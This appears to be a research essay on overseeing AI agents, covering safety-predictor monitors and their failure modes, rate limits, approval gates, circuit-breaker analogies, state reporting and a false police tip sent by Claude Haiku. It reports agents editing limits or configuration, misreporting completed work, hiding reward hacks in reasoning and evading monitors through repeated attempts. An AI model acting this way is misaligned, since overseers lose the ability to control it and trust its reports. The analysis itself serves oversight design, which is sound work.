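Agents made poor use of the predictor when consulting it was optional. In the office tasks, they consulted it in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations, but the rate at which these changes replaced an unsafe action with a safe one was at most 20%. Giving Qwen the option to consult a predictor lowered its office safety score with all three predictors that Zhao and colleagues tried. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) similarly finds that agents seldom call a simulator, and that more capable models are less likely to do so.

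Agents sometimes treat a forecast as permission to act. In one run, an agent prepared a compliance report and consulted the predictor before filing it, because filing would be irreversible. The predictor found no risk and the agent filed the report, but the benchmark recorded a breach of its access rules.

Binding prediction used 6.31 times as many tokens as no prediction in the office tasks, or about 850,000 per task instead of 135,000. In the household tasks it used 3.15 times as many. Each blocked action requires a new proposal from the agent and another forecast.

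### Looking further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also gave seven predictors recorded runs and compared their forecasts with what happened next. The forecasts covered the proposed action and up to five later actions in office tasks, or up to two in household tasks. Several predictors caught a much smaller share of risky actions when forecasting beyond the proposed action. The decline wasn't steady for every model, and it was comparatively small for Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate agents' environments.

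This decline often didn't show up in overall accuracy because most actions are harmless. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) also finds that models struggle to tell whether a run will end badly when they see only its innocent-looking beginning.

Small errors become serious over long forecasts. The survey *World Models* (2026) warns that a simulator with an error of only 1% per step can diverge dramatically from reality. If each step has a 1% chance of sending the simulation permanently off course, a 50-step forecast has only a 61% chance of staying on course.

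### When the forecasts are wrong on purpose

To find out whether agents use the content of a forecast, Zhao and colleagues tampered with the feedback in the office tasks. These are the results for Qwen:

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal binding prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanation replaced with unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
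| Verdict and advice reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Observed result of a trial run in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Safety gains persisted even when the explanations were useless. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gains need not come from agents properly using the predictions. But in the test with unrelated text, the predictor's original verdict still applied and could block risky actions. The agent lost the information it needed to correct those actions, which would explain why it completed less work.

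Reversing the predictor's verdicts blocked the actions it considered safe. The agent then achieved so little that it had few chances to break a rule. With Gemini, the reversed verdicts produced a perfect safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score.

Gemini's results are also some evidence that the content of the feedback matters. Empty, unrelated or garbled explanations lowered both of its scores. When the feedback came from running each action in a sandbox, its safety score rose to 82.4, from 72.2 with normal predictions, and its completion score rose slightly. Qwen and GLM gained no safety from the sandbox. Even an accurate result for one action doesn't prevent a violation several actions later.

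### How a monitor differs from a forward model in control

For a single tool call, a monitor is much like a forward model in a controller or the brain, because it has the exact command. The comparison is weaker for later calls because the monitor doesn't choose them.

A controller that uses prediction to cancel a delay, such as the Smith predictor, needs only the commands it has already given. A monitor that predicts six actions ahead must also predict five commands that the agent hasn't yet chosen, so it needs models of both the agent and the environment. *From Word to World* (2025) finds that a simulator's accuracy depends on which agent is acting. When the agent was the weaker GPT-4o-mini, simulated runs often agreed with reality less than 70% of the time.

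The model of the environment is also inexact. *From Word to World* reports that simulators stay accurate in well-structured settings but drift in open-ended ones. Starting a simulation from real search results raised its agreement with reality from 56% to nearly 100%. In control theory, prediction likewise works despite growing errors because it restarts from a recent measurement. SafePred and DreamGuard both take in a new observation before every action, but this doesn't help with anything the observation leaves out, such as a job the agent scheduled earlier.

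An agent, unlike a falling stick, may react to a prediction about it. In one of the household tests, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked this and told the agent to switch off the strip first, but the simulation had no way to do that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the monitor scored the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and allowed the action although the strip was still on.

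Repeated attempts make such failures more likely. If a monitor misses a dangerous action 10% of the time and the agent proposes five independent versions of it, the chance that at least one gets through is 41%. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent isn't malicious, so their results don't cover an agent that uses the monitor's explanations to find a version that will pass.

### Why 90% accuracy is not a 10% model error

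In a test, SafePred correctly classified 90.6% of individual actions from WASP. Its 9.4% error rate is not comparable to the 3% and 11% thresholds for the falling stick, which apply to errors in the constants of an equation, such as the rate at which the stick falls. An error of that kind affects every prediction in a known way, so engineers can calculate whether the loop remains stable.

SafePred gave the wrong verdict in 9.4% of cases. That figure counts all errors equally, whether they cause a brief pause or let an agent delete a database. It also depends on the mix of safe and dangerous actions. If 5 in 100 actions are dangerous, a monitor that approves everything is wrong only 5% of the time.

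A comparable figure would require a simulator to forecast a quantity over time, such as the number of faulty functions in the case of the coding agents. If it predicted a doubling every 20 minutes and the faults really doubled every 17, it would underestimate the growth rate by 15%. By the earlier calculation, a loop that relied on this forecast could work with a delay of 30 minutes but not an hour. Nobody seems to have measured an agent simulator this way.

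A monitor can still help the coding agents without accurately forecasting growth. If it blocked three quarters of the attempts to copy a faulty function, the faults would double every 80 minutes instead of every 20, and the critical delay would rise from 29 minutes to 115. This assumes its misses are random. If it always missed one kind of fault, that kind would keep doubling every 20 minutes and soon make up nearly all the faults.

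### The time the simulation takes

A simulator's running time adds to the judgement part of the total delay. If the harness holds each action until the verdict arrives, the delay only slows the agent's work. SafePred's calls averaged about 10.6 seconds across the four benchmarks in Lin and colleagues' comparison. At 5 seconds per step, a typical pace in the developers' logs described earlier, checking every action with SafePred would make each step about three times as long.

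If the agent keeps working during the check, it takes two more actions before each verdict. The monitor also falls behind, because it can check fewer than 6 actions a minute while the agent takes 12. After ten minutes it would be more than 60 actions behind, and its latest verdict would be about an action over five minutes old. Running several copies of the simulator at once would prevent the backlog, but each verdict would still arrive ten seconds late. DreamGuard avoids both problems because each call takes 0.025 seconds.

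A ten-second delay hardly matters for faults that double every 20 minutes, since they grow by only 0.6% in that time, but it matters much more for an irreversible action. If an agent takes a step every 5 seconds, a forecast that reaches its sixth action gives 25 seconds' warning, and SafePred would use more than 10 of those seconds. The rest is enough for an automatic stop, but Yue needed more than three minutes to stop her email agent. To give a person that much notice, the monitor would have to forecast at least 36 actions ahead, far beyond the range that Zhao and colleagues tested. If the agent took a step only every 25 seconds, a six-action forecast would leave almost two minutes to respond.

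## Slowing the agent with rate limits, pauses and approval gates

An overseer who can't shorten the delay can slow the agent instead, which helps the whole oversight loop, not only people responding to a forecast. The harness, or the service the agent is using, can limit how many actions the agent takes in a given time or make it stop at intervals. Either can also hold certain actions for approval, or cap how much money the agent spends and how many files it changes.

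### An allowance that refills

The usual way to limit a rate is a token bucket. A token here is a permit for one action, not a piece of text. The bucket holds up to a fixed number of tokens and refills at a steady rate. Each action uses one token, and when the bucket is empty the agent has to wait.

Suppose the bucket holds 10 tokens and gains 2 at the end of each minute. The agent wants to take 6 actions a minute, except in minutes 5 and 6, when it is waiting for a slow test:

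| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at the start | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Actions the agent wants to take | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Actions it takes | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

The agent can take at most 10 + 2t actions in t minutes. If an overseer needs 15 minutes to notice and stop a fault, at most 40 actions can follow it, compared with 90 at the agent's own pace.

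A large token bucket suits work that comes in bursts, but it also lets faulty actions through in bursts. If the damage becomes irreversible after five actions, an agent with a full bucket can take all five in under a minute. A bucket that holds only one token prevents this by spacing the actions evenly, but it also slows harmless bursts.

### What a slower pace does to the delay

If the coding agents work at half speed, their faults double every 40 minutes instead of every 20, and the critical delay for proportional correction rises from about 29 minutes to about 58. They also send the reviewer half as many requests an hour, which shortens the queue. The table applies the earlier queue formula to a reviewer who can do 12 reviews an hour and gets 10 requests an hour when the agents run at full speed.

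| Pace of the agents | Requests per hour | Mean time to a decision (minutes) | Critical delay (minutes) | Shortest possible halving time of the faults (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 30 | 29 | none |
| 90% | 9 | 20 | 32 | 37 |
| 80% | 8 | 15 | 36 | 18 |
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 58 | 7 |

Slowing the agents by a fifth halves the reviewer's delay and makes an unstable loop stable with a fair margin. The effect is this large only because the reviewer was close to full capacity. If the reviewer had plenty of spare time, the queue would hardly change, and most of the benefit would come from the slower growth.

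The calculation assumes that each action spreads faults as much as before. An agent with fewer actions available may do more with each one, for example by writing a script that does the work of ten commands, or it may save actions by skipping tests. If the agent takes half as many actions but each spreads twice as many faults, the doubling time stays at 20 minutes.

A strict rate limit can also silence a monitor whose score fades by the clock, like the one that Modgil tested.

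### Moving, then waiting

People who operate machines through a delay tend to slow down by stopping completely between movements. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how someone on Earth might control a mechanical arm in space. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people pick up a small block using a simple remote hand, with delays of up to 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, reports that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a movement without feedback, then stopped and waited to see the result before moving again.

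This made the time for a task predictable from how people performed without the delay. It is roughly

time with delay = time without delay + number of waits × (delay + reaction time)

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with a more realistic arm. Three students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate over a peg, while watching the arm on a television screen. In half of the 360 trials, the picture arrived 3.5 seconds late. Nobody had told the students how to cope with the delay, but all of them alternated between moving and waiting. Their first movements were too large in every direction, and the overshoot shrank with practice.

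The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay. By the formula, a five-second task would slow down that much if it needed about a dozen waits. The delay slowed the final positioning most, because a tight fit required many small movements, each followed by a wait. The students could carry an object across the table with larger movements and fewer waits.

In a remote surgery experiment, *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, people alternated between moving and pausing once the delay exceeded 1.5 seconds, which took longer but kept their movements accurate. When the researchers set a pace that ruled out pausing, accuracy fell substantially at those delays, and some people couldn't finish in the 90 seconds allowed.

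Black's blocks stayed where they were while the student waited, but a stick keeps falling, so moving and waiting can't balance it. The coding agents' faults are more like the blocks, because they spread only while the agents work. Suppose the agents work for 20 minutes, then stop for two hours while someone reviews the code and removes faults. The faults double during the work but don't spread during the review, so the reviewer sees the current state. If the review removes three quarters of the faults, their number halves every 140 minutes. If the agents instead worked continuously at the same average pace, a seventh of full speed, proportional correction with a two-hour delay would take at least 205 minutes to halve the faults.

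However, the review has to remove faults faster than they accumulate. If the reviewer missed about 60% of the faults, as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did with silent defects, the number of faults would rise by about a fifth in every cycle. To prevent this, the agents would have to stop after 14 minutes instead of 20.

Black also noticed that the students' arms drifted while they waited, which moved the mechanical arm, and recommended a brake to hold the mechanical arm in place. Similarly, a paused agent can still make changes through jobs it has scheduled or other agents it has started, so the harness has to stop those as well.

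The formula for the mechanical arm also gives a rough estimate of how much pauses would delay agents. With a ten-minute pause after every ten steps, Copilot's median first run of 35 steps would take about 45 minutes instead of 15. With two-hour pauses, it would take more than six hours.

### Gates and caps on consequences

Approval gates before certain actions slow the agent much less. If 0.8% of Copilot's tool calls were irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, a gate before each of them would pause roughly one run in four. If each pause lasted ten minutes, the average run would take about 18 minutes.

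A gated action does no harm while it waits for approval, however slow the reviewer is. But it is hard to decide in advance which actions to gate without adding to approval fatigue. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approved each message, she would be making every decision herself, and if she only reviewed general patterns, she would miss much of what she cares about, such as who may see confidential work. The paper proposes that she decide beforehand when the agent must hand a message over to her.

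A consequence cap limits the total effect of an agent's actions instead of their number. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that Anthropic's Claude, running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A limit on the number of sales would have made little sense, because selling was the agent's job. A $200 cap on total losses would have stopped the agent at less than a fifth of the damage, provided that the harness could track the value of what the agent gave away.

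That proviso is often hard to meet. With a bulk deletion like the one in Yue's inbox, the harness might not have a count of the affected emails until the command has run. The email service does have that count, so it is the better place for a cap on deletions.

Neither kind of limit stops a single action that does serious harm but barely counts toward the limit. Sending a customer list to the wrong address is one action, costs nothing and deletes no files, so only an approval gate or a ban would stop it. Limits on each agent also don't restrict the number of agents. If a company halves the pace of its coding agents and runs twice as many, faults and requests arrive as fast as before. A cap on the account or codebase that all the agents share avoids this.

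### What stock exchanges have learned

The largest test of pausing fast automated systems comes from financial markets. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 9% in 13 minutes, then rebounded within minutes. An investment fund had been selling futures (contracts to trade at a later date) on the S&P 500 share index. Its selling program had a rate limit of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. When other traders began passing the contracts back and forth, the volume rose and the program sold faster. A rate limit on an agent would have the same flaw if it were set as a share of everyone's activity.

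At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing fits its account. Five seconds could be enough because many of the traders were programs, but it would be too short for a person who had to read an agent's log.

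The pause applied only to the futures. Trading in shares continued, and some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges already had a rule for halting the whole share market, but the index had not fallen far enough to trigger it. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), published by the US markets regulator, contains the New York Stock Exchange's account of how the threshold has changed:

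| Rule from | Fall that triggers the first halt | Length of the halt | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 12% | 1 hour | No halts |
| 1997 | 5.4% | 30 minutes | A halt after a 4.5% fall, which the industry judged unnecessary |
| 1998 | 10% | Usually 1 hour | No halt in the Flash Crash |
| 2012 | 7% | 15 minutes | Four halts in March 2020 |

The early rules set the threshold for a halt in index points, so the equivalent percentage changed as the index rose. The exchanges shortened the halts partly because better technology let traders deal with a backlog of orders faster.

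According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, current rules stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% before 3:25 pm, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. Trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes. An overseer could similarly pause one agent after a small anomaly and all agents after a large one.

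The New York Stock Exchange argues that the trading halts of March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, calmed the market without doing harm. Prices swung less from second to second soon after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the exchange was defending its own rule, and nobody knows how the market would have behaved without the halts. On all four days the index later fell further than 7%. If the bad news justified lower prices, these falls don't mean the halts failed, but they do raise the question of whether so many halts were needed during a real shock to the economy, which the economist Hui Chen asked in an article by MIT Sloan.

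A halt also stops activity only at the venues that apply it. The share exchanges stopped automatically, but staff at the futures exchange had to stop trading by hand, which took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in that time. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had gone through after the halts began. Many of an agent's actions cannot be cancelled in this way.

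### The rush before a halt

The main argument against trading halts is that when people expect a halt, they hurry to trade before it starts, which brings it on sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that price swings and trading activity rise sharply as the market nears the threshold for a halt, and reports that market data support the model.

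The clearest failure was in China. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the trading halts of 4 and 7 January 2016 didn't stabilise the market and contributed to larger price swings. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studies a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull towards those limits was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of triggering a halt.

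In its filing with the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange replies that the American data show no magnet effect. On 11 March 2020 the index fell by 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%. On the four days with halts it kept falling afterwards, so the threshold doesn't seem to have determined where prices settled. This reply is weak because it relies on five days in one month, and because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices approach the threshold, which has little bearing on where they end up.

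*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading based on the size of price swings instead of the price level, and finds that, in theory, this reduces the side effects. An overseer could similarly pause an agent when its errors cluster, so the agent would have no fixed number of actions to use up.

Nobody seems to have tested whether AI agents hurry as they approach a limit. Some evidence suggests that they may try to change the limit. Sakana's AI Scientist tried to edit its code to extend a time limit, and the OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* could change their own configuration. A limit is therefore safer when it is set in the service the agent uses than in files the agent can edit.

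### When the limit slows the correction

A rate limit does harm if it slows the correction instead of the fault. Aircraft are the standard example. The surfaces on the wings and tail that steer a plane have a maximum turning speed. Suppose a surface can turn at 30 degrees a second, and the pilot's commands would swing it 20 degrees each way every two seconds. It can't keep up, so it swings only 15 degrees each way and lags the commands by about 0.23 seconds. If the pilot reacts to the weak response by commanding 40 degrees each way, the surface still swings only 15, but the lag grows to about 0.38 seconds.

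The delay grows as the pilot corrects harder, although a longer delay requires gentler correction. The resulting swings, called pilot-induced oscillations, contributed to the crash of a Swedish Gripen fighter at an air display in Stockholm in 1993.

Something similar happens if the coding agents also carry out the repairs. Say people take a time h to review a fault and order a correction, and the agents then take a time w to make it when working at full pace. At a fraction s of full pace, faults grow at the rate sp and the total delay is h + w/s. Proportional correction can work only if the product of the two is below 1:

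sph + pw < 1

Slowing the agents reduces the first term, which comes from the people, but leaves the second unchanged. With h at 30 minutes and w at 10 minutes, the left-hand side is 1.39 at full pace and 0.87 at half pace. If the harness exempts repairs from the limit, the half-pace value falls to 0.69. If the agents need 30 minutes to make a correction at full pace, the second term alone exceeds 1, so no limit that slows repairs along with other work can stabilise the loop.

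Stop orders and repairs therefore need their own allowance, and so does the monitor. If the monitor shares an account with the agents and the provider limits requests per minute, busy agents can use up the allowance and leave the monitor waiting.

### Who slows agents, and at what cost

Companies that sell access to language models commonly limit how many requests a customer can send, mainly to share out computing capacity, so these limits don't reflect how fast people can review an agent's work. Pan and colleagues found in 2025 that developers often cap the number of steps an agent can take. Claude Code, however, has moved toward fewer limits by making auto mode the default on most plans.

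Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and interrupt high-risk systems, but it sets no maximum speed for them. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, most agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Slowing down would have little downside for many of the systems in Pan and colleagues' survey. Elsewhere, a company that slows its agents loses output at once and may lose business to competitors that don't, while the harm it avoids is uncertain and may fall on someone else. US stock exchanges avoid this problem because uniform rules apply a market-wide halt to all of them, so none loses business to a rival that stays open. Companies that run AI agents have no comparable arrangement.

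Competition is a stronger argument against slowing everything an agent does than against approval gates before irreversible actions, because a gated agent can still search, draft and test at full speed and wait only before it sends, pays or deletes. But when the irreversible action is itself urgent, such as shutting off a failing machine or responding to an attack, only limits set beforehand can work.

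## Requiring agents to report their state

An overseer who pauses an agent still has to find out what it has done, what it was about to do and what is still running elsewhere. Logs may hold this information, but someone has to search them. A state report puts it in a fixed form, and the agent or its host (the harness and the services that carry out the agent's commands) has to send the report unprompted.

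*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), which predates most of today's agents, proposed that agents carry identifiers, that software monitor them in real time, and that the organisations running them keep activity logs. Now that agents are in everyday use, the practical questions are what a report should contain and how soon it has to arrive.

### What goes into a report

Wang and colleagues define an agent's task by four things: the result that counts as success, the conditions that must stay true throughout, the actions the agent may take, and its budget. A state report can start from these and add what has happened since. One of the coding agents might file this at 2:30 pm:

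| Part | Example entry | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fix the rounding error in billing without changing the tests | The user's instruction, with the agent's reading of it |
| Plan | Rewrite one function, run the tests, open a pull request | Agent |
| Permissions | Can edit the billing folder and the shared notes; cannot merge; no internet access | Host |
| Completed actions | 14 file edits; 1 email to a customer, which nobody can recall | Host |
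| Pending actions | A clean-up job set for midnight | Host |
| Subagents | 2 running since 2:10 pm, with the same permissions | Host |
| Uncertainty | Unsure whether refunds count as negative charges; assuming they do | Agent |
| Corrections received | The order sent at 2:05 pm, but not the one sent at 2:20 pm | Host |

The last row matters to an overseer who projects an old report forward. In the earlier example, an overseer who wrongly believed that the old report already included the first removal would estimate 71 faulty functions instead of 11. Each report therefore needs to include both the time it describes and the time the host sent it.

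The list of completed actions should record effects instead of requests. According to Wang and colleagues, agent frameworks often don't record which external effects they have already caused, so an agent restored from a checkpoint can make the same payment twice. Ordinary software prevents this by attaching an identifier to each request, which lets the receiving service discard duplicates. But an agent writes a new request when it retries, and that request may not match the old identifier. An entry such as "invoice 312 paid" avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on how the request was written.

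Such a list can be short. The agent that renamed its account to "Alex Turner" took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them, the renaming and a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. An overseer would have learned more from those two entries than from all of the agent's status messages.

Under the observability test, extra fields help only if they distinguish situations that look the same in the other records. An agent's uncertainty is probably most useful when stated as an open question, along with the assumption the agent is acting on, because a reviewer can answer a question but can do little with "80% confident".

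### How often to send it

If the agents report every *h* minutes, the delay between the start of a fault and the next report ranges from almost zero to *h* minutes. It averages *h*/2 minutes for faults that start at random moments.

Suppose the rest of the oversight loop takes 15 minutes. The faults still double every 20 minutes. The halving times come from applying the earlier formula to the average delay. The last column is for a single mistake that becomes irreversible after 30 minutes.

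| Time between reports (minutes) | Average total delay (minutes) | Longest total delay (minutes) | Shortest possible halving time of the faults (minutes) | Single mistakes corrected in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 16 | 23 | 100% |
| 10 | 20 | 25 | 45 | 100% |
| 20 | 25 | 35 | 130 | 75% |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | none | 50% |

The average is a good approximation here, and it suggests that proportional correction fails once reports are about 28 minutes apart. The exact limit is 26 minutes for an overseer who corrects at a steady rate between reports.

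Having agents report every minute instead of every ten roughly halves the recovery time. Reporting every second would save only about another minute, because the other 15 minutes of delay remain.

The host can also report on chosen events, when the agent asks for a new permission, starts a subagent, or is about to make a payment or send or delete something. Event reports add no waiting time, and if the host sends one before the action, a gate can hold the action until someone replies. They also produce less to read. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and the agent acts every five seconds, the host would report an irreversible action about every ten minutes.

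If an agent reports only certain events, its silence is ambiguous. The agent may be doing harmless work, the list of events to report may be incomplete, or the reporting software may have crashed. A regular signal shows that the software is still running, and it becomes a safety device if the agent has to stop when the signal does. Trains have long used a similar device called a dead man's switch, a pedal or handle that applies the brakes when the driver releases it.

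For an agent, the simplest version is a permission that expires. The email service might grant access for one minute at a time and renew it only after receiving a report and the owner's consent. Nobody would then have to send a stop order. If Summer Yue's email agent had needed her to renew its access from her phone every minute, she could have stopped it by not responding, although a bulk deletion already under way might still have finished.

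The designer has to decide how many missing signals to tolerate. Suppose the agent signals once a minute and the network loses 1% of signals at random:

| Missed signals in a row before the agent stops | Average time between false stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 minutes |
| 2 | 7 days |
| 3 | almost 2 years |

Waiting for three missed signals takes only two minutes longer than waiting for one. Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so false stops would be more common than if each loss were independent. A false stop halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so the harness needs a safe way to finish or undo the current step.

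A signal that arrives on time shows only that the reporting software works. The agent waiting for a reply from Alex Turner, for example, would have signalled on time until the end.

### Host records and the agent's own account

An agent's honest report of its state can be wrong. In four incidents between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the tests' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. If each model had filed a state report at the start, the permissions line would probably have read "no internet access". A host that copied the line from its own settings could have made the same mistake. The host would have had to try reaching an outside address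 to produce a reliable entry.

Agents also misreport what they have done. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported completing a task when the system's state showed they hadn't. Anthropic describes case studies in which agents altered records or mislabelled a transcript. The host should therefore write its records where the agent can't edit them.

Host records also have gaps. In the crashed multi-agent runs, the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written. The records also don't show why an agent did something. To learn that, an overseer depends on the agent's written reasoning, and there is mixed evidence on how reliable that reasoning is.

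*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025), the best-known test, inserted hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. In cases where a model had evidently used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In a second test, models learned during training to exploit planted flaws in the scoring. They used the flaws in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

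These models are almost two years old, and a hint in a multiple-choice question takes little reasoning to use. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment with hints that the models could use only by working through several steps. It reported that the written reasoning nearly always showed how the model had used the hint. Written reasoning therefore seems to be a better guide to complicated plans than to simple influences, which is encouraging for oversight because many harmful acts by an agent take planning.

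Training can make a model's reports of its reasoning less reliable. If the training score depends partly on how the reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, whatever drives its choices. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger thezvi of Anthropic's August 2026 report, lists exposing the reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot" as one of the problems. Some models also act differently when they detect that someone is watching, so reports gathered in tests may not describe how they behave elsewhere.

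An overseer can learn more by comparing the two kinds of record. If an agent reports that all tests passed but the host has no record of a test run, the mismatch is a good reason for an alarm, and software can detect it without understanding the code. The comparison can't catch a false belief that appears in both records, such as the missing internet connection.

A warning also has to lead to a correction. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool flagged something as wrong, but no response removed the error.

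### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved killing. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and one of those pages was on the police site PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com.

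The model filled in the form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic had banned the model from opening or logging in to accounts, buying anything, giving out personal details and making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms.

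The slow part came afterwards:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests | 12 |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth | 53 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

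Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* gives the date of the call to the police.

Anthropic and the police both had evidence of the event from the night it happened, so missing records don't explain why neither knew about it for ten weeks. Anthropic had a transcript of the run, and the police website had stored the tip. But the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police found it only after Anthropic told them where to look.

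Anthropic was searching its transcripts for something else during most of that time. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the search, based on the company's own account. It began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which the models were supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic then widened it to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that gave it access on purpose. In those runs, it first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins, and looked for milder ones only after finding none.

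The search reasonably started with the worst cases, so it didn't reach a mild case in an ordinary web test until near the end. In the first scan, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth break-in among them.

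The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found no other case as serious as the break-ins. If the Philadelphia run was among them, a review for break-ins could easily have missed a completed web form.

Before the test, a state report listing the permission "may submit forms on any website" might have prompted someone to object. During the test, an event report before each submission would have given a monitor the chance to hold the tip. The agent's own account might have added little, since the agent could have accurately reported that it "completed the form on the page."

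The report would have changed nothing if it had gone to a log that nobody read until September. The police found out after 81 days, and 72 of those days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip. In the oversight loop, logging was fast and waiting made up almost all of the delay.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip and several other cases, and rates the real-world impact of all of them as minimal. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Both reactions are reasonable. The tip did little harm, but a spam filter stopped it, and neither Anthropic nor the police had planned on that.

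Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Rijo, the company says its new tool blocked every case in the report. That is a weak test, because the developers presumably knew those cases when they built the tool. Rijo also notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often its models behave this way.

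### What the law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also monitor the system in operation.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

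Hardly any of this affects agents yet. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that, after amendments given final approval in June 2026, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to systems used in listed areas such as education and the administration of justice, and the later one to safety components of regulated products. An ordinary coding or email agent probably belongs to neither group, so its provider would have no duty under these articles to keep logs even after those dates.

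Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes cases where losing control of a model injures or kills someone, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

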